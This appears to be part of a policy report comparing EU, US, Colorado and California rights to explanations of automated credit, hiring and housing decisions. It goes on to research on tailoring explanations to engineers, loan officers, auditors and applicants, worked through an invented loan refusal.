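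The department kept the January start date but told businesses that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt. Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind the attorney general and that the department had not defined the phrase.

Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. In July, EPIC (2026), a US privacy organisation, and two other groups asked the department to close loopholes in the law and described harms hidden behind a corporate "black box". At the October hearing, EPIC counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Exempting every deployer whose supplier stays silent would create that problem, because a lender could avoid explaining refusals by choosing a secretive supplier. Holding the lender responsible gives it a reason to reject such products, and gives suppliers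 who want customers in Colorado a reason to make their systems explainable.

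## What must the person affected be told?

In a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month, the EU's highest court ruled that a lender can't refuse to explain a decision just because the scoring method is a trade secret. For decades, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, and new rules in Colorado and California will give job applicants and tenants similar rights from 1 January 2027. One of the main differences between these laws is how they treat decisions where an employee looks at the score first.

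### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22) concerned a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone company refused to give her a contract, or to extend one, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about how it had used her data. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had. It had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian federal court ruled that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already met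 its obligation, even though it had disclosed nothing more since the ruling.

CK then took the city to court. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value.

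The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's account. She had good reason to check it, because the information she received included a score that showed very good credit, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court asked the EU court how much CK was entitled to know. The EU court answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the ruling in her favour.

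### What counts as an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to access their data. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU court has read this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach a specific result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

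Legal scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, because only its preamble mentions an explanation of the decision reached. The court based its answer mainly on the purpose of the right. Article 22 lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, and they can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

The court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have met the agency's obligation by itself. The invented lender's formula is simple enough that a four-row table of points might pass this test, but a neural network's weights would not. Even if its procedure is complex, a company must describe it well enough for the person to understand which of their data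 it used.

The court suggested telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation. For example, a lender could tell the loan applicant that they would have been approved if they had used 20% of their card limit. But the court said only that the Vienna court could find such information sufficient. If the lender's letter mentioned only card use, the applicant would not know that the lender had also used their missed payments and job history. A lender would be safer listing all three factors and then giving the counterfactual.

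The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful. The agency had to explain how it actually reached the unfavourable result, including why this differed from the result it had reported to CK. By the same standard, a lender can't copy a language model's stated reason into a letter without testing it.

Applicants can also use the general right of access to obtain their data and check it for mistakes. The court noted that this right covers the credit profile an agency has created. The loan applicant could therefore ask for the values 10, 2 and 90 as well as the score of 445.

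### Who decides what is a trade secret?

Under the ruling, a company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might have.

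Austrian law had gone further in protecting companies by denying access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The EU court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a provision, because a country can't decide in advance the result of balancing that must be done case by case.

The company therefore no longer has the final say on what to keep secret. But the process can still be slow for the applicant, who may have to complain and then wait for an authority with enough expertise to assess a scoring model. A company can also delay an explanation for a long time even after losing in court, as CK's case shows.

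A simple scorecard is difficult to keep secret. If four applicants compared their own data and scores, they could usually calculate the invented lender's whole formula. A company with a more complex model has more to protect, but it can usually name the main factors without revealing the model.

### When a score counts as a decision

The right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) applies to the decisions covered by Article 22. These decisions are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

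These rules seemed to leave a gap when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. The first could argue that it had decided nothing, while the second might know very little about how the score worked. The EU court closed this gap in December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A credit agency can therefore owe someone an explanation when another company refuses them a contract.

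The hypothetical lender calculates its own score, and a loan officer confirms the result. If the officer really considers the application, the decision is not based solely on automated processing, and the applicant may lose the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). If the officer just approves whatever result the policy produces, a regulator could treat the review as a formality. The log showing that the review took about a minute would support the applicant's case.

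In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI Omnibus that postponed the high-risk duties. One change would confirm that a company may use a fully automated decision for a contract even if a person could have made it. Another would let companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, when someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might then argue that an applicant was requesting data only to prepare a lawsuit. Neither change would remove the right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision.

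### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 can help people when an employee makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as a credit-scoring or recruitment system. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

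The lender that refused the loan could explain that its policy is to refuse applicants who score below 550, that this applicant scored 445 and that an officer confirmed the refusal. It would presumably also have to mention card use and missed payments, but Article 86 does not define "main elements". The article also sets no deadline for the answer.

The right under Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR continues to govern fully automated decisions. It also excludes the Annex III systems used in critical infrastructure, and it does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. If the software that advised a doctor is high-risk only under the medical devices law, the patient may have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of it.

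It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties in Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Commission's consolidated text shows no amendment to it. On this reading, people have been able to use it since August. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also in Chapter III, so a deployer could argue that no Annex III system counts as high-risk until December 2027. No court or regulator appears to have settled the question. A lender that can already explain its decisions gains little by waiting for an answer.

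### US credit notices

In the US, a lender must explain a refusal whether or not it used AI. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the *principal reasons*, meaning the few main grounds, or tell the applicant they can request them.

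These reasons must be specific. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the pass mark, so "Your score was 445" would not be enough. The official commentary to Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also requires the lender to give the actual reasons, even when an applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness.

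However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying that 10 months was too short or how many months would have been enough. An EU lender that used a counterfactual would have to be more precise.

The commentary lets the lender choose the reasons from a scorecard by comparing the applicant with either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use another method that produces results substantially similar to those of either comparison.

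The invented lender's letter would depend on which of these two baselines it used. If it gave two reasons, it would cite card use and missed payments when comparing the applicant with all applicants, but time in the job and card use when comparing the applicant with people who barely passed. Both letters would be acceptable, but only the first would prompt the applicant to check the missed payments for errors. The lender could avoid this problem by naming all three of its factors, but this would not work for a lender with fifty.

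If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the credit bureau and tell the applicant how to get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. This gives the applicant another way to discover that a payment was wrongly recorded as missed.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, applied the rules on reasons to complex algorithms in circulars published in 2022 and 2023. It said that lenders could not use a model if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. They also could not choose the closest reason on a sample form if the real one was missing. The bureau can withdraw this guidance, but lenders must still give specific and actual reasons because Regulation B and its official commentary require this.

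### Colorado's notice within 30 days

Colorado's law extends beyond credit to areas such as jobs, housing and education. Under the final text from the Colorado General Assembly, a deployer must tell people that it uses automated technology before that technology influences an important decision about them. A prominent public notice or link is enough. If the result is unfavourable, the deployer must send more information within 30 days of the decision:

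- a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it;
- a simple way to request further details, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of the person's rights and how to use them.

The person can have incorrect data corrected and ask someone to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". They can't demand correction of a score, opinion or prediction. The loan applicant could have a false record of a missed payment corrected, but not the score of 445.

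The law does not require a deployer to give reasons for the decision, but the Colorado Department of Law added this requirement in its August draft rules. Citing "internal standards or policies" was not specific enough, but citing "credit score and length of employment" was. The second example is not very demanding, since someone who learns that their credit score was too low still doesn't know what lowered it.

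The August draft was stricter about *inferences*, which are conclusions a system draws from other data. In one example, an employer rejects an applicant because a system has inferred their socioeconomic status from their work history and location. The employer would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it. Otherwise, the applicant might check their work history, find it accurate and never learn what the system had inferred from it.

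If a score was a principal reason for a decision, the draft required the deployer to disclose the score and the data used to produce it. In one example, a landlord charges a tenant two months' rent as a deposit instead of one because a system gave the tenant a risk score of 82 out of 100 for property damage. The landlord would have to state the score in the notice and explain that it was based on the tenant's rental history and credit score. The draft also required deployers to include in the notice any fact that led to automatic refusal, such as a felony conviction, and any missing information that prevented a decision in the person's favour.

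These provisions would have added less for people refused a loan. Under the August draft, a lender that sent the notice required by federal credit law only had to add an explanation of how to request further details and use the Colorado rights. Job applicants and tenants had more to gain, because federal law often does not entitle them to the reasons for a decision.

Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that Colorado's attorney general adopted a new version of the rules on 19 November, although it was not yet final on 3 December. Deployers should check the adopted wording on reasons, inferences and scores instead of relying on the August draft. The adopted rules keep the 30-day deadline for the notice and allow 15 days to answer a request for more information. If a person asks for human review, the deployer must confirm the request within 10 days and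 finish the review within 45 days. AI "may not assist" in the review, which might prevent a reviewer from using a language model to summarise the file.

The attorney general may not be able to enforce the law when it takes effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's previous AI law on 27 April 2026. The legislature replaced that law in May, but *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new one as well. According to Staney, enforcement is on hold until two weeks after the judge rules in that case.

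Some sectors may have little to do under the new law. The version before the Colorado General Assembly on 6 May exempted medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration. It also exempted most healthcare organisations covered by federal health privacy law, except when they made employment decisions. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms counted as compliant for their insurance business.

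### California's right of access

California's regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They are part of the state's general privacy law and cover significant decisions in areas including lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business must tell people before it uses the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

People can also ask how a business used the technology to make a decision about them. The business must explain why it used the technology, how the technology processed their data to produce an output, and how that output affected the decision. It has 45 days to respond and can extend this by another 45. Unlike Colorado, California does not require a business to send an explanation automatically after a refusal, so people have to know to ask for one.

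The California rules also cover fewer organisations. Zweifel-Keegan notes that many systems fall outside them because the underlying privacy law applies only to certain businesses. That law excludes nonprofits and most small companies. It also exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy law, so someone refused a bank loan may get little from the California right, though they would still receive the reasons required by Regulation B.

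### If an employee saw the score first

Colorado and California differ most in how much influence a system must have on a decision before people gain any rights. California's rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A business can avoid them if an employee knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

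Colorado's law applies if an AI system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result. Under the adopted rules that Staney describes, the state presumes that the output meets this test if it is a score, ranking or recommendation that the deployer reviews before or during the decision. The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information and had enough time, expertise and authority.

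In one example from the rules, a hiring manager interviews every candidate, reviews their work samples and also sees an AI score for each. The state presumes that the score mattered, but the employer can probably rebut this with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager just hires the first person on a ranked list, the employer can't rebut the presumption. The loan officer's one-minute confirmation would be very weak evidence of an independent review.

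The rules also accept evidence that an employer has made a decision that contradicted the system's output, which could help show that staff don't follow the system automatically. But an officer who carefully reviews accurate scores may rarely have reason to disagree with them, so a lack of disagreement doesn't prove that the review was superficial.

Systems can also influence decisions without giving a score. Colorado excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review, an exception that Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* calls helpful. If a language model's summary of a CV leaves out the candidate's best qualification, a recruiter may reject the candidate, and nobody has to tell them about the tool.

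### The laws compared

| Law | What triggers the right | What the person can learn | Deadline | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing, including some credit scores | On request, the procedure and principles actually applied, and the personal data | One month, with a possible extension of two months | Trade secrets and other people's data, after case-by-case balancing |
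| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of an Annex III high-risk system | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | Critical infrastructure; decisions for which other EU law already gives this right |
| US Regulation B | A refusal of credit, with or without AI | The specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to request them | Usually 30 days from a completed application | Different rules for some business borrowers |
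| Colorado | An unfavourable decision that an automated output materially influenced | The decision, the technology's role and the person's rights, with more details on request | 30 days from the decision | Trade secrets, if the deployer says that it is withholding information; fraud prevention |
| California | A significant decision in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | On request, the purpose and logic of the technology and how its output affected the decision | 45 days, with a possible extension of 45 days | Nonprofits and most small businesses; trade secrets; some financial data |

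The UK and South Korea give people similar rights. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more fully automated decisions than EU law does, but organisations must still inform people about significant ones and let them contest the result. South Korea's privacy law lets people request an explanation of a fully automated decision and, in some cases, reject it. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also provides for clear explanations of the main criteria behind an AI system's results, as far as is technically and reasonably possible.

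### Are Colorado's rules too strict or too weak?

Business groups argue that Colorado's threshold is too low. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, warned that a threshold differing from California's would make it harder to comply in several states. It wanted Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a person has full authority over the decision, even if that person consults their output.

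Authority on paper does not show that anyone used it. Under the presumption CCIA proposed, a lender using a general-purpose tool could avoid its duties under the Colorado law by adding an employee who almost always agrees with the output. The adopted rules are more reasonable because a deployer can avoid these duties by showing that a real review took place. Following one threshold in both states would be simpler for a company, and the adopted rules create extra work, since an employer may have to record what each recruiter read and how much time they had.

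In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions in the October draft went beyond the law. The requirement to give principal reasons is open to this objection, because the legislature asked only for a description of the decision and the technology's role. But it also told the attorney general to write rules that would give people "meaningful and understandable information". A notice that said only "We used an automated score" would do this poorly, though a court could still decide that the department had exceeded its powers.

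Crenshaw also proposed introducing the most important duties first, such as human review, if the state would not give businesses a full year to comply. This could reduce the initial burden, but a reviewer can't properly reconsider a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Delaying the duty to give reasons would also leave applicants less able to say what the reviewer should check.

EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, asked for stronger rules, and Colorado's law gives them grounds for concern. Companies decide for themselves whether information is a trade secret and only have to tell the person that they are withholding something. In the EU, a company that claims a trade secret has to let an authority or court assess the claim. Colorado also limits human review to what is commercially reasonable, so a company may try to refuse a review because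 it would cost too much.

People in Colorado can't sue under the new law over a vague or missing notice, and a company usually has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act. This is sensible for a small business that has made an honest mistake, but a corrected notice two months later does very little for someone who has lost an apartment to another tenant.

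## How do you decide what each group needs to know?

The law sets a minimum for what a lender must tell a refused applicant, but it doesn't specify what else would help the applicant or what to show an engineer who is looking for a fault. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several ways to decide, which start from a person's role, what they want, what they already know or what they ask. None of these is enough in the refused loan case, because people's information needs don't always correspond to their jobs.

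### Starting from a person's role

As Tomsett, Braines and colleagues argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), nobody can say whether a system is interpretable without saying who has to interpret it. They define six roles and apply them to several cases, including a loan application:

| Role | In the loan example | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | The software company, or the lender's own developers | To understand the system well enough to improve it |
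| Operators | Staff who deal with applicants | To enter the right data and pass on useful information |
| Executors | Senior employees who set the lending rules | To make good decisions |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | To know why, and to challenge or change the result |
| Data-subjects | Earlier applicants whose records helped to train the model | To know how the system uses their data |
| Examiners | Regulators and ombudsmen | To investigate past decisions or test the system |

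It helps to separate operators from executors. The loan officer can tell the applicant that their score of 445 is below the pass mark of 550, but only the managers who set the pass mark can explain why it is 550.

A lender could easily overlook the earlier borrowers whose records analysts used to fit the formula. If one of these borrowers has their record deleted, the formula will still deduct 40 points for each missed payment until an analyst refits it. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that people may want to know about such consequences before they ask for deletion.

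For examiners, the lender has to store each explanation or be able to reproduce it. Tomsett and colleagues say a reproduced explanation should be identical to the original. This can be difficult with estimated Shapley values, because a second estimate may differ, so it is safer to store the explanation in the trace.

A standard from the engineering association IEEE also divides people into groups, but adds levels of transparency that a tester can check. *IEEE P7001*, a paper about the draft, lists five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale, from level 0 for no transparency to level 5. In the draft, a system at level 3 for users can explain on request what it has just done, and a system at level 4 can explain what it would do in a given situation. IEEE has since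 ratified the standard, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023).

A buyer could specify level 4 for users and test whether a product reaches it, which is much more precise than asking for "explainable AI". But IEEE wrote the standard for autonomous systems, and its five groups fit an accident better than a loan decision. Someone refused a loan does not operate the lender's software but has far more at stake than a bystander.

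Lists of roles also differ. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) lists developers, theorists, ethicists and users, but has no separate category for people affected by a decision. Tomsett and colleagues could not fully agree on whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when software recommends a treatment, since the doctor is responsible for the advice but the patient decides whether to follow it. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), Suresh, Gomez and colleagues object that a role such as "consumer" of a model could cover both doctors and patients, although they probably need different explanations.

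### What people want from an explanation

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) lists 29 things that people hope to gain from explanations, drawn from more than 100 publications. Users such as loan officers want to know how far to trust a system, and developers want to check that it works as intended. Affected people want fairness. Regulators want to know who is accountable for a mistake, and deployers want a system that people accept and that complies with the law. Most of the publications claimed that explanations would help with these aims without testing whether they do.

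The aims of an explanation can conflict. For example, a lender that wants people to accept its decisions might write a reassuring letter that persuades an applicant not to contest a wrong decision.

An explanation also can't achieve some of the aims. Langer and colleagues distinguish knowing whether a system is fair from the system being fair. An explanation might help a regulator discover that the lender's formula is unfair, but someone would still have to change it.

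"Fairness" is also too broad a need to guide what a lender puts in a letter. Suresh and colleagues deal with this by dividing needs into three levels. The broadest needs are understanding and trust. Below these are seven objectives, such as improving a model, acting on its output or contesting a decision. The most specific needs are tasks, such as judging how reliable one prediction is or finding out what information the model used.

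Suresh and colleagues do not assign objectives to particular roles. Lawyers and activists, as well as the person affected, may want to contest a decision, and someone who knows nothing about machine learning may be the first to notice a fault. The same task can also serve different objectives. To decide how much weight to give a score, a loan officer needs to know that scores are less accurate for people with short credit histories. An applicant with a short history could use the same fact to argue for a review.

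### What people already know

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) rates four groups on their technical knowledge and their knowledge of the field in which people use the system, such as banking or medicine. Developers have high technical knowledge but little knowledge of the field, while bankers and doctors are the reverse. Auditors are in the middle on both, and patients and customers are low on both.

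These ratings might help a lender choose its vocabulary, but they understate what an applicant knows. The applicant may be the only person who knows that they made the second "missed" payment on time. Suresh and colleagues call this *personal* knowledge, which comes from experience. They distinguish it from *formal* knowledge, such as the mathematics of a model, and *instrumental* knowledge, such as how to use a software tool. Each kind can be about machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting.

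A letter that cites "two missed payments" rather than just "poor credit history" lets the applicant compare the claim with what they remember. Including the dates makes this easier.

Instrumental knowledge matters for professionals. One finance professional whom Evite and colleagues interviewed had shown a business team charts of Shapley values, but the team could not understand them. The team was used to regression coefficients, which are weights like those in the lender's formula. The interviewee had to sort the charts by hand into simpler patterns that matched how the team already thought. The team could work with numbers, so classing its members as "non-experts" would not have revealed the problem.

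Suresh and colleagues also consider an explanation of a loan decision incomplete without its social context. Their example is *redlining*, or denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, which can still affect lenders' data. This history could help an auditor who finds that a lender refuses far more people in one district than in another. It would be less useful in a letter to an applicant, because it would not show which facts to check or how to contest the result.

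### The questions people ask

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treat an explanation as an answer to a question. They compiled a bank of questions in nine categories and matched most of them to methods that could answer them. For the refused loan, the categories might produce the following:

| Category | Question about the loan | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did analysts use to build the formula? | Past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them |
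| Output | What does a score of 445 mean? | About 30% of past borrowers with similar scores defaulted |
| Performance | When is the score less accurate? | When someone has a short credit history |
| How | How does the lender score applicants in general? | The formula |
| Why | Why did this applicant score 445? | Mainly card use, compared with the average applicant |
| Why not | Why didn't the applicant pass? | Mainly a short time in the job, compared with people who barely passed |
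| What if | What if the applicant repaid half the card balance? | The score would be 512.5, still a refusal |
| How to be that | What would be enough to pass? | Cutting card use to 20% |
| How to still be this | What could change without changing the refusal? | Removing both missed payments, for a score of 525 |

Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 designers who worked on AI products at IBM. The interviews produced 170 questions from users, and the bank's categories covered 124 of them. Twenty-two of the other 46 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere. The rest included questions about how a system changes over time, what its terms mean and what experience other people have had with it.

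The designers often ranked "why" questions highest and performance figures lowest. They mentioned only three user questions about what would change a result. This is weak evidence about what loan applicants want, because the designers were reporting what other people had asked, and many of their products helped professionals with analysis or decisions. Someone who has just been refused a loan has a much stronger reason to ask what would get it approved.

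The interviews are more useful for showing why people ask. One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users needed to know the cause of a delay to choose what to do next. They could do nothing about the weather, but a quick phone call might help if the cause was something small. Liao and colleagues conclude that people's next actions should guide the choice of explanation.

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) describes how to collect such questions directly from users. In a project to predict harmful events in healthcare, the researchers interviewed nine doctors and research nurses. They recommend asking users which questions the AI must answer to be useful, why they would ask each one, and what a good answer would look like. This lets researchers learn what users need without first explaining technical methods such as Shapley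 values. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) reports that other researchers also prefer to discuss people's aims first, because data scientists may find it hard to discuss explanation methods with them.

But people can't ask about things they don't know exist. An applicant who paid off their card on 5 September won't ask how old the lender's figures are if they assume the lender checked that day. So a lender also needs its own checklist.

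### UK guidance and public records

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, published a checklist of this kind in 2020. Their guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, has six types of explanation:

- rationale: the reasons for the decision;
- responsibility: who was involved, and whom to contact for a review;
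- data: what information the organisation used, and how;
- fairness: what it did to avoid bias;
- safety and performance: how accurate and reliable the system is;
- impact: how the system's use and decisions may affect people.

Organisations choose which types of explanation to put first based on their field, how seriously the decision affects someone, the data, the urgency and the audience. Someone refused a loan might need the rationale, data and responsibility explanations first, since they may want to correct a record and ask for a review. Safety and performance may matter more to a patient who must choose a treatment within the hour.

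The guidance predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which changed the UK's rules on automated decisions. The six types are still a useful checklist, but organisations should check its legal advice against the ICO's current guidance.

Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies describe the tools they use in two tiers, for different audiences. The first tier is a short, plain description of how and why the body uses a tool, and the second gives more technical detail, such as the data and the model. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* credits the standard to the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

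Suppose a council used the invented lender's formula to award hardship loans. Residents could read in the first tier that the council scores applicants on their debts and employment. A researcher could look in the second tier for the data sources and test results. Neither tier would show why one resident scored 445, because the record describes the tool, not individual cases.

### Several versions from one record

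Zhu and colleagues propose a design they call "shared evidence with audience-specific views". Engineers, decision-makers and the public each get their own version, and all link to the same evidence. Each version lists its simplifications and where to find more detail. If the evidence changes, someone has to review every version that depends on it.

In the loan example, the trace would be the shared evidence. If the credit bureau corrected its record of a missed payment, the lender would have to update the officer's screen and consider whether to send the applicant a new letter. If the lender kept a separate file for each audience, it could easily correct one and forget the others.

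Evite and colleagues interviewed a consultant who certifies AI systems and already varies the detail in a similar way. The customer gets a simple reason, such as a balance that is too low. Explanations of earlier steps in the decision are increasingly technical because they are for developers or auditors.

Zhu and colleagues have only worked through hypothetical cases, so they have not shown that their design improves anyone's understanding. The design also costs money to maintain, and they accept that one version may be enough if people's needs are similar. A lender whose decisions depend on three factors might be able to give its officers and applicants almost the same page.

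### A procedure for choosing

None of these works sets out the procedure below. Its order, the rule about using the least information, and the link to the trace of a single case are this report's synthesis. The rest comes more directly from the sources.

1. Name the reader. A list of roles helps to avoid forgetting anyone, and Suresh and colleagues' types of knowledge help to establish what the reader already knows.
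2. Name what the reader must be able to do next, as Liao and colleagues suggest. If the law gives the reader a right, such as contesting the decision, include it.
3. List the questions that the reader must be able to answer to do this. The question bank is a starting point, but real readers should add to it.
4. Choose the least information that answers those questions, without going below the legal minimum. This rule follows from Miller's finding that people expect a selection of causes, though Miller did not test it as a way to write notices.
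5. Link every statement to the trace. This adapts Zhu and colleagues' shared evidence to a single decision.
6. Test the explanation by giving readers a task. Langer and colleagues describe studies that asked people to predict what a model would do for someone with a given profile. Asking "Was this clear?" would reveal much less.

The second step affects the result most. An engineer and an auditor may both understand the formula, but the engineer wants to repair a fault, while the auditor wants to know whether the lender followed its own rules.

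### Four explanations of the refused loan

Applied to the invented refusal, the procedure might produce these versions:

| Reader | What they must do next | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Decide whether the system worked correctly and, if not, find the faulty step | Case 20817. Preparation code 1.8: 10 months in job; 2 missed payments; 4,500 ÷ 5,000 = 90% of card limit. Formula 3.2: 650 + 10 − 80 − 135 = 445. Policy 12: refuse below 550. Recalculation from stored inputs: 445, no difference. Links to the log entries. |
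| Loan officer | Confirm the refusal, override it or ask for more information | Score 445; pass mark 550. Compared with the average applicant: card use −75, missed payments −60, time in job −40. About 30% of past borrowers with similar scores defaulted. The score is less accurate for people with short credit histories. The card balance is 14 days old. If card use is now 20% or less, the applicant passes. Correcting the missed payments alone would not be enough. |
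| Auditor | Check whether the lender followed its rules and treated similar applicants alike | Everything above, plus: policy 12 in force since 1 September, with the name of the manager who approved it. Officer 118 opened the case at 14:31 and confirmed the refusal by 14:32. Baseline for the reasons: average applicant. Full text of the letter. Results and overrides for all applicants who scored from 435 to 455 that month. |
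| Applicant | Check the facts, contest the decision or prepare a better application | We refused your loan because you scored 445 and we require 550. Our software calculated the score, and a loan officer confirmed the refusal. Compared with our average applicant, three things lowered your score: you were using 90% of your card limit (4,500 of 5,000 on 31 August), your credit report shows two missed payments, and you had been in your job for 10 months. With card use of 20% and no other changes, you would have passed. If any of this is wrong or out of date, tell us and we will look again. You can also ask for your full record. |

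The applicant's letter would also need the contact details and legal information that apply where they live, such as the name of the credit bureau.

The officer's version mentions the age of the card balance because that could change what the officer does. If the applicant paid off the card on 5 September, the score with an up-to-date balance would be 580, enough to pass, so it could be worth asking for a recent statement. Proof that one payment was on time would help to correct the file but would not change the result.

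If the lender used an old balance, the engineer would find no fault when recalculating the result, because the software correctly processed the figure it received. The auditor might notice that the lender often refuses people because of old balances and recommend changing the policy. The applicant can see the balance's date in the letter and object.

The officer's screen and the applicant's letter use the same baseline. If the baselines differed, the screen and the letter could show different main reasons, and an applicant who phoned the officer would reasonably think one of the explanations was wrong.

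The lender could test the letter by asking people outside the company which facts they would check and what they would do if one was wrong. It could ask officers whether removing one missed payment from the case would change the result. An officer who says yes has misunderstood how far the score is from the pass mark. The lender could also ask engineers to find a fault that a colleague had planted, such as preparation code that counts a payment twice.

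### People who don't fit one group

One person can have several roles. In another of Tomsett and colleagues' examples, a driver who plans a route on a phone operates the system, makes the decision and is affected by it. One of the lender's engineers might also apply for a loan there. Under the procedure, what someone is told depends on what they are doing at the time. As an applicant, the engineer should get the letter and the same rights as any other applicant, and should not use their work access to change or investigate their own case.

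Members of one group can also differ widely. Dhar and colleagues point out that a senior cardiologist and an overburdened junior doctor may have very different amounts of time for an explanation and different levels of trust in automation. Needs also change with experience, so an officer who has read a thousand scores no longer needs a reminder of what 445 means. A lender can't write a separate explanation for every person, but it can give everyone in a group the same short version and let them open more detail.

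This is better than guessing how much someone will understand. An applicant may be an accountant, or may take the letter to a debt adviser who can follow the formula. If the lender hides the calculation from all applicants because most won't want it, the people who could find a mistake won't see it either.

### When tailoring becomes selective telling

The most serious objection is that a lender could use "what the reader needs" as an excuse to tell applicants very little. Dhar and colleagues warn that developers often get rich detail while the people with the most at stake get vague reasons. In their hospital example, designing an explanation around the doctor can leave the patient with no explanation, even though the approach seems sensible.

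Requiring all versions to be consistent with the same record partly answers this objection. The lender then can't tell the applicant that time in the job was decisive and tell the regulator that card use was, unless it also states the baseline used for each explanation. Software can check that each number in a letter matches the trace, and an auditor can compare the letter with what the officer saw.

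A letter can match the trace and still harm the reader by leaving something out, for example if it mentions only card use. The lender should therefore also check whether anything it left out would have changed what the reader did next.

What the applicant needs to know depends on who decides what that next action is. If the lender assumes that the applicant only has to accept the decision, "We refused your application" is enough. The rights to correct data and contest a decision prevent this, because they give the applicant options that the lender can't rule out. Where the law gives no such rights, the lender should ask applicants or consumer groups what the letter ought to help people do.

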